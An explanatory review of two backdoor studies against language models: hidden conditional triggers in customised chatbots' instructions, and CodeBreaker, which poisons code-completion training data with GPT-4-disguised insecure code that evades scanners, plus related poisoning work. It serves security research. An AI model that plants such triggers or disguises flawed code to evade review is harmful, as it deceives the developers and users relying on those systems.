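# Two Backdoor Attacks on Language Models at USENIX Security 2024: Instruction Backdoors and CodeBreaker

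## What a backdoor is, and what each attacker controls

A backdoor in a machine learning system is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input meets a condition the attacker chose. On all other inputs, the system works normally. This condition, called the trigger, may be a word, a sentence structure, a topic or a line of code. The payload is the output the attacker wants when the trigger is present. For example, a spam filter with a backdoor might sort messages correctly except when they contain a particular nonsense word, which makes it let them through.

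Two papers from the 33rd USENIX Security Symposium, held in August 2024, describe backdoor attacks on systems built on large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) put the backdoor in the written instructions of a customised chatbot and leave the underlying model unchanged. In *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) put it in the training data of a model that suggests code to programmers. The payload of their attack, called CodeBreaker, is insecure code disguised to evade the tools that look for it.

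### How researchers measure a backdoor

A backdoor has to fire when the trigger is present and do no visible damage when it is absent, so it takes two numbers to describe one. The attack success rate (ASR) covers the firing. For tasks in which the model assigns a label to a text, Zhang and colleagues compute it as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[M(\text{prompt}(x'_i)) = y_t\big]$$

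where N is the number of triggered test inputs, x′ᵢ is one of them, prompt(x′ᵢ) is the full text that goes to the model M (instructions included), and y_t is the label the attacker wants. The bracket counts 1 if the model gives that label and 0 if it does not. If 380 of 400 triggered messages come back with the attacker's label, the ASR is 0.95.

An attack success rate (ASR) means little without a baseline. Random guessing gives an ASR of 0.5 with two possible labels but about 0.07 with fourteen, so an ASR of 0.5 indicates a real effect only in the second case.

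Clean accuracy covers the damage. It is the accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and the useful comparison is with the same model under honest instructions. (The paper's own labels can mislead: its "clean ACC" is the score of the honest version, while "backdoor ACC" is the one that would reveal damage.)

Code suggestions have no single right label, so Yan and colleagues count insecure suggestions instead. In their main tests, they request ten suggestions for each of 40 unfinished programs that contain the trigger. They report how many of the 400 suggestions are insecure and how many of the 40 programs led to at least one insecure suggestion. These measures can give quite different results. In one test of an older attack that they re-ran, 22 of the 40 programs (55%) led to an insecure suggestion, but 154 of the 400 suggestions (38.5%) were insecure. Instead of clean accuracy, they use perplexity,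 a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary code, and HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems.

### Written instructions and public code

A customised LLM is a general model plus a fixed set of written instructions for one task. The best-known examples are OpenAI's GPTs, which people can build without programming by describing the task in ordinary language. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a GPT that looks up upcoming concerts at the Sphere in Las Vegas and makes a playlist of the artists. Each time someone uses a customised LLM, software combines the instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, and the user's input into one text, called the prompt, which the model continues. This doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

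A code completion model learns from its training data to predict what comes next in the code a programmer has typed. Training a language model from scratch is expensive, so developers usually take an existing one and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. *TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) reports that for code, this dataset comes largely from public repositories on sites such as GitHub, with limited vetting. If most programs in the data follow one kind of line with a certain function call, the model suggests that call, and anyone who can add enough examples of a different call can change what it suggests. Data poisoning means adding harmful examples where someone will collect them as training data.

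### The two threat models

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and controls, and what the victim can see and do. The two papers' threat models differ on nearly all of these points.

| | Instruction backdoor | CodeBreaker |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The provider of a customised LLM | The owner of some public code repositories |
| What the attacker writes | All of the instructions | A small part of the fine-tuning data |
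| What the attacker cannot touch | The model underneath | The training process and the programmer's own code |
| Victim | Someone who builds the customised LLM into an application | Someone who fine-tunes a code completion model on public code, and the programmers who use it |
| What the victim sees | Outputs only | The collected files and the model's suggestions |
| What the victim can check | Behaviour on test inputs | Both the files and the suggestions, with scanning tools |

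The instruction backdoor depends on the provider's instructions staying secret. Providers keep their instructions private to protect their intellectual property, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so the victim has no reason to be suspicious when a provider refuses to show them. The attacker also needs someone to choose their product and build on it.

CodeBreaker's attacker does not need to deal with the victim, and one set of files could be used to train several companies' models. But the files must first be collected as training data. Dataset builders tend to choose popular repositories, and popularity on GitHub is cheap to buy. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) found that about 600 stars, the site's version of a "like", could put a repository among the top 5,000 in Python, and that several online services purported to sell stars. The files must also pass the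 victim's checks. Yan and colleagues assume that the victim runs static analysis, which scans code for known flaws without running it, or asks an LLM such as GPT-4 to look for them, and that the attacker does not know which tools the victim uses. These conditions are harder for the attacker than those assumed in earlier papers in this line.

### Can a prompt hold a backdoor?

In machine learning, "backdoor" has usually meant something that a model picks up in training. Yan and colleagues restrict the word to that meaning in a footnote. Zhang and colleagues describe the typical backdoor the same way, but they put theirs in the prompt instead, as a conditional sentence: if the input has a certain feature, give this answer. They call this a backdoor because it has the same two goals as the older kind, which are to keep the system useful on ordinary inputs and to make it misbehave on triggered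 ones.

One can object that a model that obeys a conditional sentence is just following its instructions. The platform that hosts the sentence can read it in plain text and remove the backdoor completely by deleting it, which isn't possible when training has spread a behaviour over millions or billions of weights. Zhang and colleagues concede that their attack "does not hide the backdoor instructions", but argue that review is unreliable in practice because people cannot check over 3 million GPTs by hand and automatic review makes mistakes.

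The objection seems right about the platform, which can read the instructions and hasn't yet caught the malicious one, but wrong about the victim, who can't read them. Schuster and colleagues note that an attacker could simply write a backdoor into a closed-source plugin for a code editor, whereas people might notice and remove the lines in an open-source one. The closed plugin's code would still be called a backdoor even though its vendor can read it. Someone who builds on a customised LLM without access to its instructions is like the plugin's user, and for that person the conditional sentence does everything a trained backdoor would do.

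The backdoor's location still matters when removing it. A trained backdoor is copied whenever the model's weights are, whereas an instruction backdoor is in the prompt and isn't copied with them. But replacing the model may not remove an instruction backdoor, because it works on any LLM that follows instructions well enough.

### What the trigger is for, and who supplies it

A provider who writes every instruction could tell the model to misbehave all the time, but a customer who tried the product on a few dozen examples would reject it. If the model misbehaves only when it sees a trigger, it passes the trial unless a test input contains that trigger. When a share p of ordinary inputs contains the trigger, the chance that at least one of n test inputs does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a trigger that appears in one input in a thousand, 200 tests have about an 18% chance of including it. For a nonsense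 string that nobody types, the chance is close to zero.

If ordinary users never type the trigger, someone has to insert it to activate the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues say the attack takes place after the victim has integrated the customised LLM, but they don't specify who inserts the trigger. In the experiments, they do it themselves. Presumably, a real attacker would do it as an outside user of the victim's application, for example by emailing spam to an address protected by a backdoored filter. This works only if the application accepts text from strangers.

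A topic trigger needs no such help, because ordinary users write about the topic anyway. Testers are also much more likely to encounter it by chance. If a quarter of news stories concern the trigger topic, ten test stories will include at least one with a probability of about 94%, although the tester still has to notice that the label is wrong. Clean accuracy does not reveal the backdoor, because Zhang and colleagues compute it for topic triggers only on the remaining topics.

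In code completion, the attacker has no access to the input. Schuster and colleagues concluded that the trigger must therefore already occur in other people's code, at a point where programmers make a choice that affects security. Yan and colleagues test triggers that vary widely in how well they meet this condition. One is an import line that programmers who use Flask, a Python toolkit for web applications, would typically write anyway. Another is a fixed English comment that a stranger seems unlikely to type word for word. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the Flask line is more likely to activate the backdoor in practice than an arbitrary import, and they treat the choice of trigger as separate from what their attack adds.

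### The attacks before CodeBreaker

CodeBreaker builds on work that Schuster and colleagues published at USENIX Security in 2021. They made models recommend insecure options such as ECB, an encryption mode that leaks information because it turns identical blocks of text into identical blocks of ciphertext. With data poisoning alone, a completion model based on GPT-2 suggested ECB first in every test case. Pythia, a completion model with an older design, never ranked ECB first but had it among its top five suggestions in about 92% of cases.

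The insecure code was in plain view in the poisoned files. When Aghakhani and colleagues rebuilt the attack under the name SIMPLE, a single existing rule in Semgrep, a static analysis tool, found every poisoned file. Their own first attack, COVERT, moves the insecure code into comments and docstrings (the explanatory text inside a program) because such tools generally skip them. COVERT was almost as effective as SIMPLE. With 0.2% of the fine-tuning data poisoned and ten suggestions per prompt, a model with 350 million parameters produced at least one insecure suggestion on 41.25% of the relevant prompts, compared with 41.88% for SIMPLE. However, the payload still appears verbatim in the poisoned files, so a plain text search finds it.

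TrojanPuzzle, their second attack, leaves the most suspicious word out of the poisoned files. The model learns from varied examples to copy a word from the surrounding code into the gap, so the attack works only if the programmer's own code contains the missing word. The rate fell to 20.42% in the same test. Yan and colleagues consider this requirement a serious weakness because it makes the attack hard to trigger. That seems too harsh for the main example, since Aghakhani and colleagues report that over 98% of the files with the relevant context in their data already import the word. An attacker who needed a rarer word would have more trouble.

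Yan and colleagues make two other criticisms that are harder to answer. A victim can remove the payloads of COVERT and TrojanPuzzle by stripping all comments before fine-tuning. All three attacks also make the model suggest openly insecure code, which a scan of the output will catch regardless of what the training files look like. CodeBreaker puts disguised code in the working part of the program, so the code is disguised in both the training files and the model's suggestions.

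### Custom GPTs since 2024

OpenAI plans to retire custom GPTs, the platform Zhang and colleagues had in mind, according to its help page *GPTs in ChatGPT*. Plugins, which combine reusable instructions, reference files and connected apps, will replace them. Personal accounts can no longer create GPTs or publish new ones in the store, but existing GPTs still run. In the affected Enterprise workspaces, creation ended on 26 October 2026, and the standard retirement date is 11 December 2026. Enterprise workspaces that have an approved deferral or fall under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, have until 11 February 2027. The transition applies to all plans but may differ between them, according to OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*.

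The help pages also show that the 2024 scenario only partly matches how GPTs are used. GPTs run inside ChatGPT, and OpenAI directs anyone who wants an assistant in their own product to its API, the interface through which outside software calls the model. A victim who "integrates" a customised LLM is therefore more likely to be using a third party's service, which adds hidden instructions to a model called through an API, than a GPT from the store. Some people can also read a GPT's instructions. OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* lists a permission that lets selected collaborators view a GPT's configuration, and a setting that lets administrators block third-party GPTs or allow only approved ones. The assumption of hidden instructions holds best for a stranger's public GPT. Plugins will also carry instructions that one person writes and another relies on, so the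 threat applies to them too wherever the second person cannot read those instructions.

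## Backdoors written into a chatbot's instructions

The conditional sentence in an instruction backdoor can specify many kinds of trigger. Zhang and colleagues tested specific words, sentence structures and topics as triggers, and ranked them by how hard they are to notice in an input.

### Three kinds of trigger

Suppose a customised LLM labels news sentences as positive or negative, and an attacker wants it to answer "positive" regardless of what the sentence says. Without a backdoor in its instructions, the model labels "Investors lost their savings after the bank collapsed" as negative.

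With a word trigger, the attacker puts a chosen string in front of the sentence and leaves the rest unchanged. Zhang and colleagues use two letters that don't form an English word. The model only has to detect the string, but anyone who reads the input can also see it.

With a structure trigger, the attacker rewrites the sentence to open with a subordinate clause, such as "After the bank collapsed, investors lost their savings." The rewritten sentence keeps its meaning and contains no strange words. But people often write such sentences, so the backdoor can fire by accident and reduce the accuracy it is supposed to preserve.

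With a topic trigger, the attacker doesn't change the sentence. If the trigger topic is business, any sentence about business can activate the backdoor. The model therefore has to classify each sentence twice, first by topic and then by sentiment. Zhang and colleagues have it write down the topic before the sentiment, a simple form of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The worked examples in the prompt show both labels, and they exclude any example on the trigger topic that contradicts the attacker's label. The customer also gets a topic label they may not have asked for, but a provider could easily present it as a feature.

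### How the experiments worked

Zhang and colleagues ran the attacks on six models: LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude-3 Haiku. They used five text classification datasets: SST-2 (sentiment, two labels), SMS Spam (two labels), AGNews (news topics, four labels), Amazon (product types, six labels) and DBPedia (kinds of thing, such as "village" or "film", fourteen labels). The test sets had between 400 and 4,000 texts. Each prompt normally contained four worked examples.

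For word and structure triggers, the model did each dataset's usual task. For topic triggers, it labelled sentiment on every dataset except SST-2, and the dataset's usual label served as the topic. The researchers took the correct sentiment labels from four existing classifiers and kept only texts on which all four agreed. This probably made the sentiment task easier than in real use.

To compare attack success rates (ASRs) across datasets with different random-guessing baselines, suppose the model obeys the backdoor instruction on a share s of triggered inputs and otherwise gives the attacker's label at the guessing rate b. Then

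$$\text{ASR} = s + (1-s)\,b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\text{ASR} - b}{1 - b}.$$

This correction is rough, because a real model's answers aren't random when it doesn't follow the instruction. But the correction makes the weak results easier to interpret.

### Where the triggers worked and where they failed

Word triggers worked best. On SMS, every model gave the attacker's label every time, an ASR of 1.000. GPT-4's ASR was at least 0.966 on every dataset. The lowest ASR was Mixtral's 0.293 on Amazon when the attacker's label was "toys and games", which corresponds to following the instruction about 15% of the time. Amazon reviews average 92 words, and Zhang and colleagues suspected that Mixtral gives less weight to the start of a long text. For another Amazon label, moving the trigger from the start to the end did raise Mixtral's ASR, from 0.486 to 0.684. Repeating the trigger word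 raised LLaMA2's ASR up to a point but lowered Mistral's from 0.916 to 0.478.

Attack success rates for structure triggers exceeded 0.8 in most cases, but LLaMA2 reached only 0.381 to 0.590 on DBPedia. After the correction above, this means LLaMA2 followed the backdoor instruction about 33% to 56% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the instruction may be too complex for LLaMA2, or that the fourteen labels may make the prompt so long that the model produces answers outside the list. Claude-3 scored at least 0.946 on the same dataset.

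Topic triggers worked well on DBPedia, where the ASR ranged from 0.890 to 1.000 across all six models. They were much weaker on SMS when the trigger topic was "legitimate", meaning not spam. GPT-4 reached 0.585 with "negative" as the attacker's label and 0.690 with "positive". Guessing would give 0.5, so GPT-4 followed the instruction on roughly 17% and 38% of messages. With spam as the trigger, it reached 0.960 and 0.965.

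Zhang and colleagues say the gap exists because the models struggle with spam detection itself. That doesn't fit GPT-4, which scored 0.973 on spam detection in the same paper when its instructions contained no backdoor. The reason may instead be that "legitimate" isn't really a topic. Unlike business stories, which share a subject, legitimate text messages have little in common except that they aren't spam.

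*SLIP* (Wu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) independently re-tested all three attacks on GPT-3.5, Claude-3 and the newer DeepSeek-V3 before testing a defence, and found a similar ranking. Word triggers succeeded almost every time, and structure triggers succeeded on 92.9% to 99.6% of inputs. Topic triggers, which are the hardest to notice, were the least reliable. They succeeded on 93% of Amazon inputs for GPT-3.5 and 96% for Claude-3, but on AGNews the rates were only 52.8% for GPT-3.5, 68.4% for Claude-3 and 76.2% for DeepSeek-V3. Zhang and colleagues report higher rates for GPT-3.5 on AGNews, from 81.9% to 99.4%.

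As a control, Wu and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 the same inputs containing word and structure triggers with and without the backdoor instruction. The model made far fewer errors without the instruction, so the triggered text alone doesn't explain the high success rates. However, the automatic rewriting used for structure triggers cut Amazon reviews from 94 words to 25 on average. This removes much of a review's content, so the rewriting isn't always as harmless as it is in the bank example. An attacker who writes their own message wouldn't have this problem.

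### Does the backdoor harm ordinary use?

According to the abstract, the attacks work "without compromising utility". This is close to true for GPT-4 with word triggers, where clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.033. Some models did better with the backdoor than without it. For example, LLaMA2's accuracy on SST-2 rose from 0.785 to 0.918 with a structure trigger, which suggests that small changes in either direction may come from the wording of the prompt.

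Other results contradict the claim. When the attacker's label was "spam", Claude-3's accuracy on SMS fell from 0.943 to 0.835 with a word trigger and to 0.755 with a structure trigger. With "legitimate" as the topic trigger, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 0.890 to about 0.63.

This last comparison isn't entirely fair, because the lower figure covers only spam messages while the baseline appears to cover the whole dataset, half of which is spam. Sentiment might be harder to judge in spam, but that can't explain the whole drop. Even if the version without the backdoor had labelled every legitimate message correctly, it would have needed to score at least 0.78 on spam to average 0.890. The remaining drop of about 15 percentage points seems to come from the backdoored instructions.

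The re-test by Wu and colleagues found a worse case, in which GPT-3.5's clean accuracy on SST-2 was only 57.5% with a structure trigger, compared with 93.4% with a word trigger. A model that gave the attacker's label to every review would score about 50%, so this backdoor may have been activating on a large share of ordinary inputs. Any customer who ran a basic trial would reject such a product.

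The original paper also has internal inconsistencies. For Claude-3 with a topic trigger on Amazon, the main results give an accuracy of 0.935 and an ASR of 0.910. A separate test of where to put the backdoor sentence gives those figures for placing it after the worked examples, and 0.586 and 0.760 for placing it before them, which is supposedly the default. Mixtral's ASR for one structure trigger is 0.926 in the main results but 0.684 in the position test. Zhang and colleagues don't explain either difference. The main results may therefore mix settings, and single figures are less trustworthy than the overall pattern.

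The attacks usually preserve accuracy but sometimes reduce it sharply. The attacker, who provides the chatbot, can limit this problem by testing many versions in private and releasing only one that works. Victims never see a version without the backdoor, so they can't tell if accuracy has dropped by five points.

### Instructions or worked examples?

An attacker could instead leave the instructions clean and corrupt the worked examples. Zhang and colleagues tried this on SST-2 with two corrupted examples out of four. The attack success rate was between 0.395 and 0.530, about chance, compared with 0.895 to 1.000 for the backdoor instruction. Models apparently follow a stated rule much more easily than one they have to infer from two examples.

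Combining the two methods weakened the attack, though the researchers had expected it to help. With eight worked examples and a word trigger on Amazon, corrupting two of the examples cut GPT-3.5's ASR from 0.992 to 0.478 and Mistral's from 0.971 to 0.279. Clean examples mattered mainly because they showed the output format. Without any, most models scored near zero on both accuracy and ASR for topic triggers, because they didn't produce the two labels in the required form. Going from two examples to eight made little difference.

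The order of the prompt affected some models more than others. Moving the backdoor sentence after the examples reduced GPT-4's attack success rate for a word trigger from 0.995 to 0.595, while LLaMA2's rose slightly.

### Are more capable models more exposed?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more powerful models might be more susceptible because they follow instructions better. A model that often fails to follow its instructions will often fail to follow a backdoor instruction too.

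The best evidence comes from harder tasks and longer prompts. The attacker wanted the model to refuse translation and summarising requests that contained the trigger word, and to answer maths problems that contained it with a fixed number. To test prompt length, the researchers went back to labelling sentiment on SST-2 and surrounded the backdoor sentence with more and more ordinary text. The table gives the ASR in each case.

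| Model | Translation | Summarising | Maths | 61-word prompt | 357-word prompt | 1,084-word prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.995 | 0.625 | 0.510 | 0.967 | 0.730 | 0.483 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.000 | 0.275 | 0.120 | 0.895 | 0.876 | 0.390 |
| Mixtral | 1.000 | 0.375 | 0.085 | 0.998 | 0.941 | 0.811 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.865 | 0.998 | 0.966 | 0.806 |
| GPT-4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.940 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
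| Claude-3 Haiku | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.915 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.993 |

With instructions that contained no backdoor, the attack success rate was zero on the first three tasks. In the prompt-length columns, guessing gives 0.5, so the backdoor had no visible effect on LLaMA2 or Mistral in the longest prompt. GPT-4 and Claude-3 still followed it almost every time. This difference matters in practice because long prompts are common in real products.

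The pattern has exceptions. Mixtral, with 46.7 billion parameters, did worse than the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 on summarising and maths, although the researchers ran Mixtral in a compressed form to save memory, which may have hurt its performance. On SMS with "legitimate" as the trigger and "negative" as the attacker's label, GPT-4 scored 0.585, well below Mixtral's 0.850 and Claude-3's 0.915. Comparing six models from different companies also can't separate the effects of size, training and general ability. The results fit the idea that instruction-following matters, but they don't show that every gain in capability increases the risk.

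Two related attacks also succeeded more often on stronger models. *BadChain* (2024) puts a corrupted reasoning step into the worked examples, and its average ASR was 97.0% on GPT-4 and 76.6% on Llama2. *DarkMind* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses hidden instructions whose trigger appears in the model's own reasoning rather than in the user's input. On commonsense questions where the model detected the trigger, the attack succeeded 26.0% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 72.0% on o1, an OpenAI model built for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-3.5 often detected the trigger but failed to carry out the extra reasoning the attacker wanted.

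### Tests on newer models

The word trigger still works on models from 2025 and 2026. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested it as a baseline on GPT-5.4, Gemini-3-Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Large 3, using tasks about program code rather than sentiment. The average ASR across the four models was 0.972 for getting vulnerable code labelled "safe" and 0.945 for getting a phishing link into a code comment.

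For insecure code, the average was 0.863 with one type of flaw and about 0.469 with another. When the instructions contained no backdoor, the same triggers produced the attacker's output at most 7.5% of the time, so the backdoor instruction was causing it. Two years of progress in general ability hadn't stopped models from following that instruction.

These figures don't show whether exposure keeps rising with capability. GPT-4 already scored at or near 1.000 on most of the simple tasks, so later models could hardly score higher, and the code tasks are too different for a direct comparison. It is safer to conclude that a model needs a certain level of ability to carry out a conditional instruction reliably, and that today's commercial models are well past that level for simple triggers.

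There is less evidence on the other two triggers. Chen and colleagues, whose testing ended in March 2026, left these triggers out because they depend on natural language. *AKRASIA* (2026), a paper on backdoors in reasoning models that write code, calls attacks of this kind on reasoning models "underexplored".

### A real GPT's instructions

Zhang and colleagues also tested their attack on a real product, a GPT called All-around Writer whose instructions were publicly available. They added a sentence telling the GPT to refuse any input containing the trigger word. On 200 summarising tasks, the attack success rate was 0.85. Summaries of ordinary inputs scored 0.372 on ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. The original instructions scored 0.374, a difference too small for a customer to notice.

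The researchers never published a backdoored GPT. They ran the open models on their own machines and accessed the commercial ones through APIs. The case study shows that the attack works inside a real product's prompt, but it doesn't test whether OpenAI's review would have allowed that prompt into the store.

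## Backdoors learned from poisoned code

The provider of a customised LLM can write a backdoor as a plain instruction, but the attacker in CodeBreaker has to teach the model the backdoor through example programs.

### How CodeBreaker works

The attack has three stages. First, the attacker takes insecure code that scanners would detect and has an LLM (GPT-4 in the paper) rewrite it until they miss it. The rewritten code must still work and keep the same flaw. Next, the attacker puts this code and a trigger into ordinary-looking programs and publishes them. Finally, a victim fine-tunes a code completion model on a collection that includes these programs, and the model learns to suggest the disguised code when the trigger appears.

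The published files include both secure and insecure programs. Each insecure file is a copy of a secure one, with the trigger added and the secure code replaced with insecure code. The contrast helps the model learn to associate the trigger with the insecure code.

Yan and colleagues studied three flaws in detail, all in Python. The first allows cross-site scripting. A web page displays visitors' text without neutralising any code in it, so an attacker's script can run in other people's browsers. The second disables certificate checks, so the program connects to a server without confirming its identity, and someone who intercepts the connection can read or change the data. The third opens a server to all networks, which may let outsiders reach a service meant for internal use.

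Disguising the code more heavily gets it past more scanners but also moves it further from the original. The researchers measure this with a similarity score of 1 − d, where d is the normalised edit distance between the two programs' syntax trees (diagrams of their structure). For the cross-site scripting flaw, the three CodeBreaker variants in the experiments scored 0.88 (built to evade static analysis), 0.75 (built to evade GPT-4) and 0.69 (built to evade the ChatGPT website).

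The most heavily disguised code was also harder for the model to reproduce. In a manual check of the cross-site scripting results, 97.2% and 98.2% of the malicious suggestions from the first two variants worked, compared with 84.6% for the ChatGPT variant. Some of these failures occurred because the code exceeded the limit on suggestion length. The similarity score measures only structure, and even a small structural change can look odd to a human reviewer.

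### Do scanners miss the disguised code?

The researchers made 50 disguised versions of each of 15 flaws and ran them through five static analysis tools. They had used three of the tools (Semgrep, Bandit and Snyk Code) to develop the disguises and kept only versions that all three missed, so the 100% evasion rate against those three was guaranteed. The other two tools are a fairer test. SonarCloud missed at least 94% of the versions of every flaw it had a rule for. CodeQL was the hardest to evade, but it still missed 62% to 100% of the versions, depending on the flaw.

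Rewriting with an LLM worked much better than rewriting with conventional rules. When the researchers replaced GPT-4 with 20 such rules, no version of the cross-site scripting or open-server flaws got past all five tools. Two of the 102 versions of the certificate flaw did.

GPT-4 is also a better scanner than the static tools, so flaws needed heavier disguise to evade it. When the researchers disguised 30 flaws this way, GPT-4 reported no vulnerability in 25 cases, only unrelated problems in two, and new warnings caused by the disguise itself in three. Llama-3 and Gemini Advanced, which were not used to develop the disguises, did slightly better. Llama-3 caught one of the 30 flaws and Gemini Advanced caught five.

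These results depend on how the researchers counted. GPT-4's answers vary, so the researchers scanned each disguised flaw ten times in the 15-flaw test. GPT-4 missed nine of the flaws every time, but it missed the cross-site scripting flaw in eight of the ten scans and the certificate flaw in seven. If repeated scans were independent, three in a row would all miss the cross-site scripting flaw about 51% of the time and the certificate flaw about 34% of the time.

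The researchers also counted a miss whenever GPT-4 did not identify the original flaw, even if it reported a different one, as it did for their example of disguised cross-site scripting code. A victim who discarded every flagged file would have removed that example but also lost a lot of good code, because GPT-4 wrongly flagged all 20 harmless snippets that used one common Python feature and 13 of 20 that used another.

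The 2024 results come from using GPT-4 both to disguise the code and to scan it. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that newer models such as GPT-5 identify some of the disguised code that got past GPT-4, so a victim with a newer scanner would be better able to detect old poisoned files.

### How often the poisoned model suggests insecure code

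For the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter version of CodeGen, a family of code models from Salesforce. The training set had 80,000 Python files from popular GitHub repositories. The attacker supplied 160 of them (0.2%). Twenty were secure files, and the other 140 were seven copies of each secure file's insecure counterpart.

After each of three passes through the data, the researchers collected ten suggestions for each of the 40 test programs, both with and without the trigger. They repeated this at three levels of randomness and reported the highest count.

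When the trigger was a fixed English comment, CodeBreaker's three variants produced between 95 and 185 insecure suggestions out of 400 for the cross-site scripting flaw. Among the earlier attacks, SIMPLE produced 154 to 162, COVERT 25 to 32 and TrojanPuzzle 14 to 45. CodeBreaker was therefore about as effective as SIMPLE, the best of them, and it also hid the flaw.

The paper reduces the earlier attacks' counts to zero because scanners catch all of their suggestions, but it leaves CodeBreaker's counts unchanged. This overstates CodeBreaker's advantage, because the static-analysis variant isn't designed to evade GPT-4, and GPT-4 sometimes catches even the variant designed to evade it.

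The poisoning didn't visibly damage the model's general ability. With the comment trigger, perplexity was between 2.83 and 2.87, compared with 2.80 to 2.90 for a model fine-tuned on clean data, and scores on the HumanEval programming problems didn't fall. This isn't surprising, since 99.8% of the training files were ordinary.

### Does the backdoor stay quiet without its trigger?

Some versions of the attack, which the paper's title calls "easy-to-trigger", also activate without the trigger. The table gives the number of insecure suggestions out of 400, as a range across the three variants and three training passes. The "arbitrary import" loads an unrelated package, and the "usual import" is one the task normally needs, like the Flask line.

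| Flaw | Trigger | With trigger | Without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | Comment | 95–185 | 0–2 |
| Cross-site scripting | Arbitrary import | 122–197 | 9–80 |
| Cross-site scripting | Usual import | 107–175 | 7–32 |
| Disabled certificate checks | Comment | 100–178 | 0–1 |
| Disabled certificate checks | Arbitrary import | 60–166 | 0–6 |
| Disabled certificate checks | Usual import | 7–44 | 0–20 |
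| Server open to all networks | Comment | 9–211 | 2–129 |
| Server open to all networks | Arbitrary import | 62–263 | 7–123 |
| Server open to all networks | Usual import | 78–232 | 42–203 |

The comment was the least realistic of the three triggers, but for the first two flaws the models rarely suggested insecure code without it. Models trained with import lines as triggers did so more often. In the worst case, the static-analysis variant for the open-server flaw gave 232 insecure suggestions with the usual import and 203 without it. That model had mostly learned to suggest insecure code whenever a program opened a server.

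In the certificate case, the usual import had the opposite problem and rarely activated the backdoor. Yan and colleagues suggest that the training set contained over 700 ordinary files with the same import, which diluted the effect of the 160 poisoning files. Lines that programmers often write are also common in training data, so the model trains on many examples of what normally follows them.

The ratio of poisoned to clean examples may also explain the leaks. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs to plant a backdoor in an AI agent, using different numbers of each. When the poisoned examples didn't outnumber the clean ones, 31 of the 36 models that learned the backdoor fired on at most 2% of untriggered requests. When poisoned examples were the majority, only 7 of 27 models were this selective.

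CodeBreaker's three cases fit this pattern. Based on the paper's file counts, a random set of 80,000 files would contain about 760 ordinary programs relevant to the certificate flaw, 100 relevant to cross-site scripting and 75 relevant to the open-server flaw. Each case had 140 insecure files, and leakage was lowest for the certificate flaw and highest for the open-server flaw. But three cases are weak evidence, and Yan and colleagues explain the third differently. It changes a value in an existing function call, which they consider a more complex alteration than those in the other two cases.

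When the trigger is one of the usual imports, the counts without the trigger may be the more realistic ones. The researchers inserted the trigger at the start of the function being completed, but programmers normally put imports at the top of the file. A program that is about to open a server will almost always have imported the tools for it already, so most of the "untriggered" test programs probably contained the trigger line, or one like it, in its normal place. If so, an ordinary Flask programmer would see the disguised code in 7 to 32 of 400 suggestions, rather than 107 to 175.

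An attacker who wants to produce as many insecure programs as possible might not mind leaks, since scanners miss the leaked code too. The researchers also tested a version with no separate trigger, in which any function that does the relevant task can set off the attack. In this version, at least one of 50 suggestions was insecure for about 38% to 41% of the test programs. It is the easiest version to activate, but it is closer to ordinary data poisoning than to a backdoor because there is no untriggered case within the task.

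Later work has produced more selective backdoors. *Poison with Style* (2026) uses the formatting of the code as the trigger. In a test of one flaw, the poisoned model produced vulnerable code for 90.9% of triggered prompts and 5.8% of untriggered ones. The original model did so for 3.4%.

Yan and colleagues don't report a similar baseline, which makes their comparison with earlier attacks harder to interpret. About 11% of the relevant files in their certificate data already disabled the check openly, so some of the insecure suggestions SIMPLE gave without a trigger may have come from ordinary code.

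### Larger models and larger training sets

The researchers repeated the cross-site scripting test on a CodeGen model with 2.7 billion parameters and describe the attack as on par with, or slightly better than, the attack on the smaller model. This description fits the number of programs that led to at least one insecure suggestion after three passes, which was 20, 23 and 16 of 40 for the three variants, compared with 18, 19 and 18 on the smaller model. But the total number of insecure suggestions was lower on the larger model for two of the variants (82 compared with 123, and 96 compared with 141) and higher for the third (104 compared with 95).

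After one pass, the larger model was much further behind, with 59, 76 and 33 insecure suggestions compared with the smaller model's 178, 185 and 118. Its counts had risen by the third pass, so longer training might have closed the gap.

A different kind of attack provides clearer evidence on model size. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained agents from scratch on data that was 0.1% poisoned, so that a trigger would make them run a malicious command. They counted a success if any of 32 attempts at a prompt produced the command. With their more effective trigger, the success rate was 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion.

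In a million-file dataset, an attacker needs 2,000 poisoned files if success depends on their making up 0.2% of the total, but 160 might still be enough if it depends only on their number. Yan and colleagues tested this by doubling the training set to 160,000 files while keeping the same 160 poisoning files, which halved their share to 0.1%. After three passes, the average for the static-analysis and GPT-4 variants fell from 132 insecure suggestions to 65.5, while the ChatGPT variant stayed at 95.

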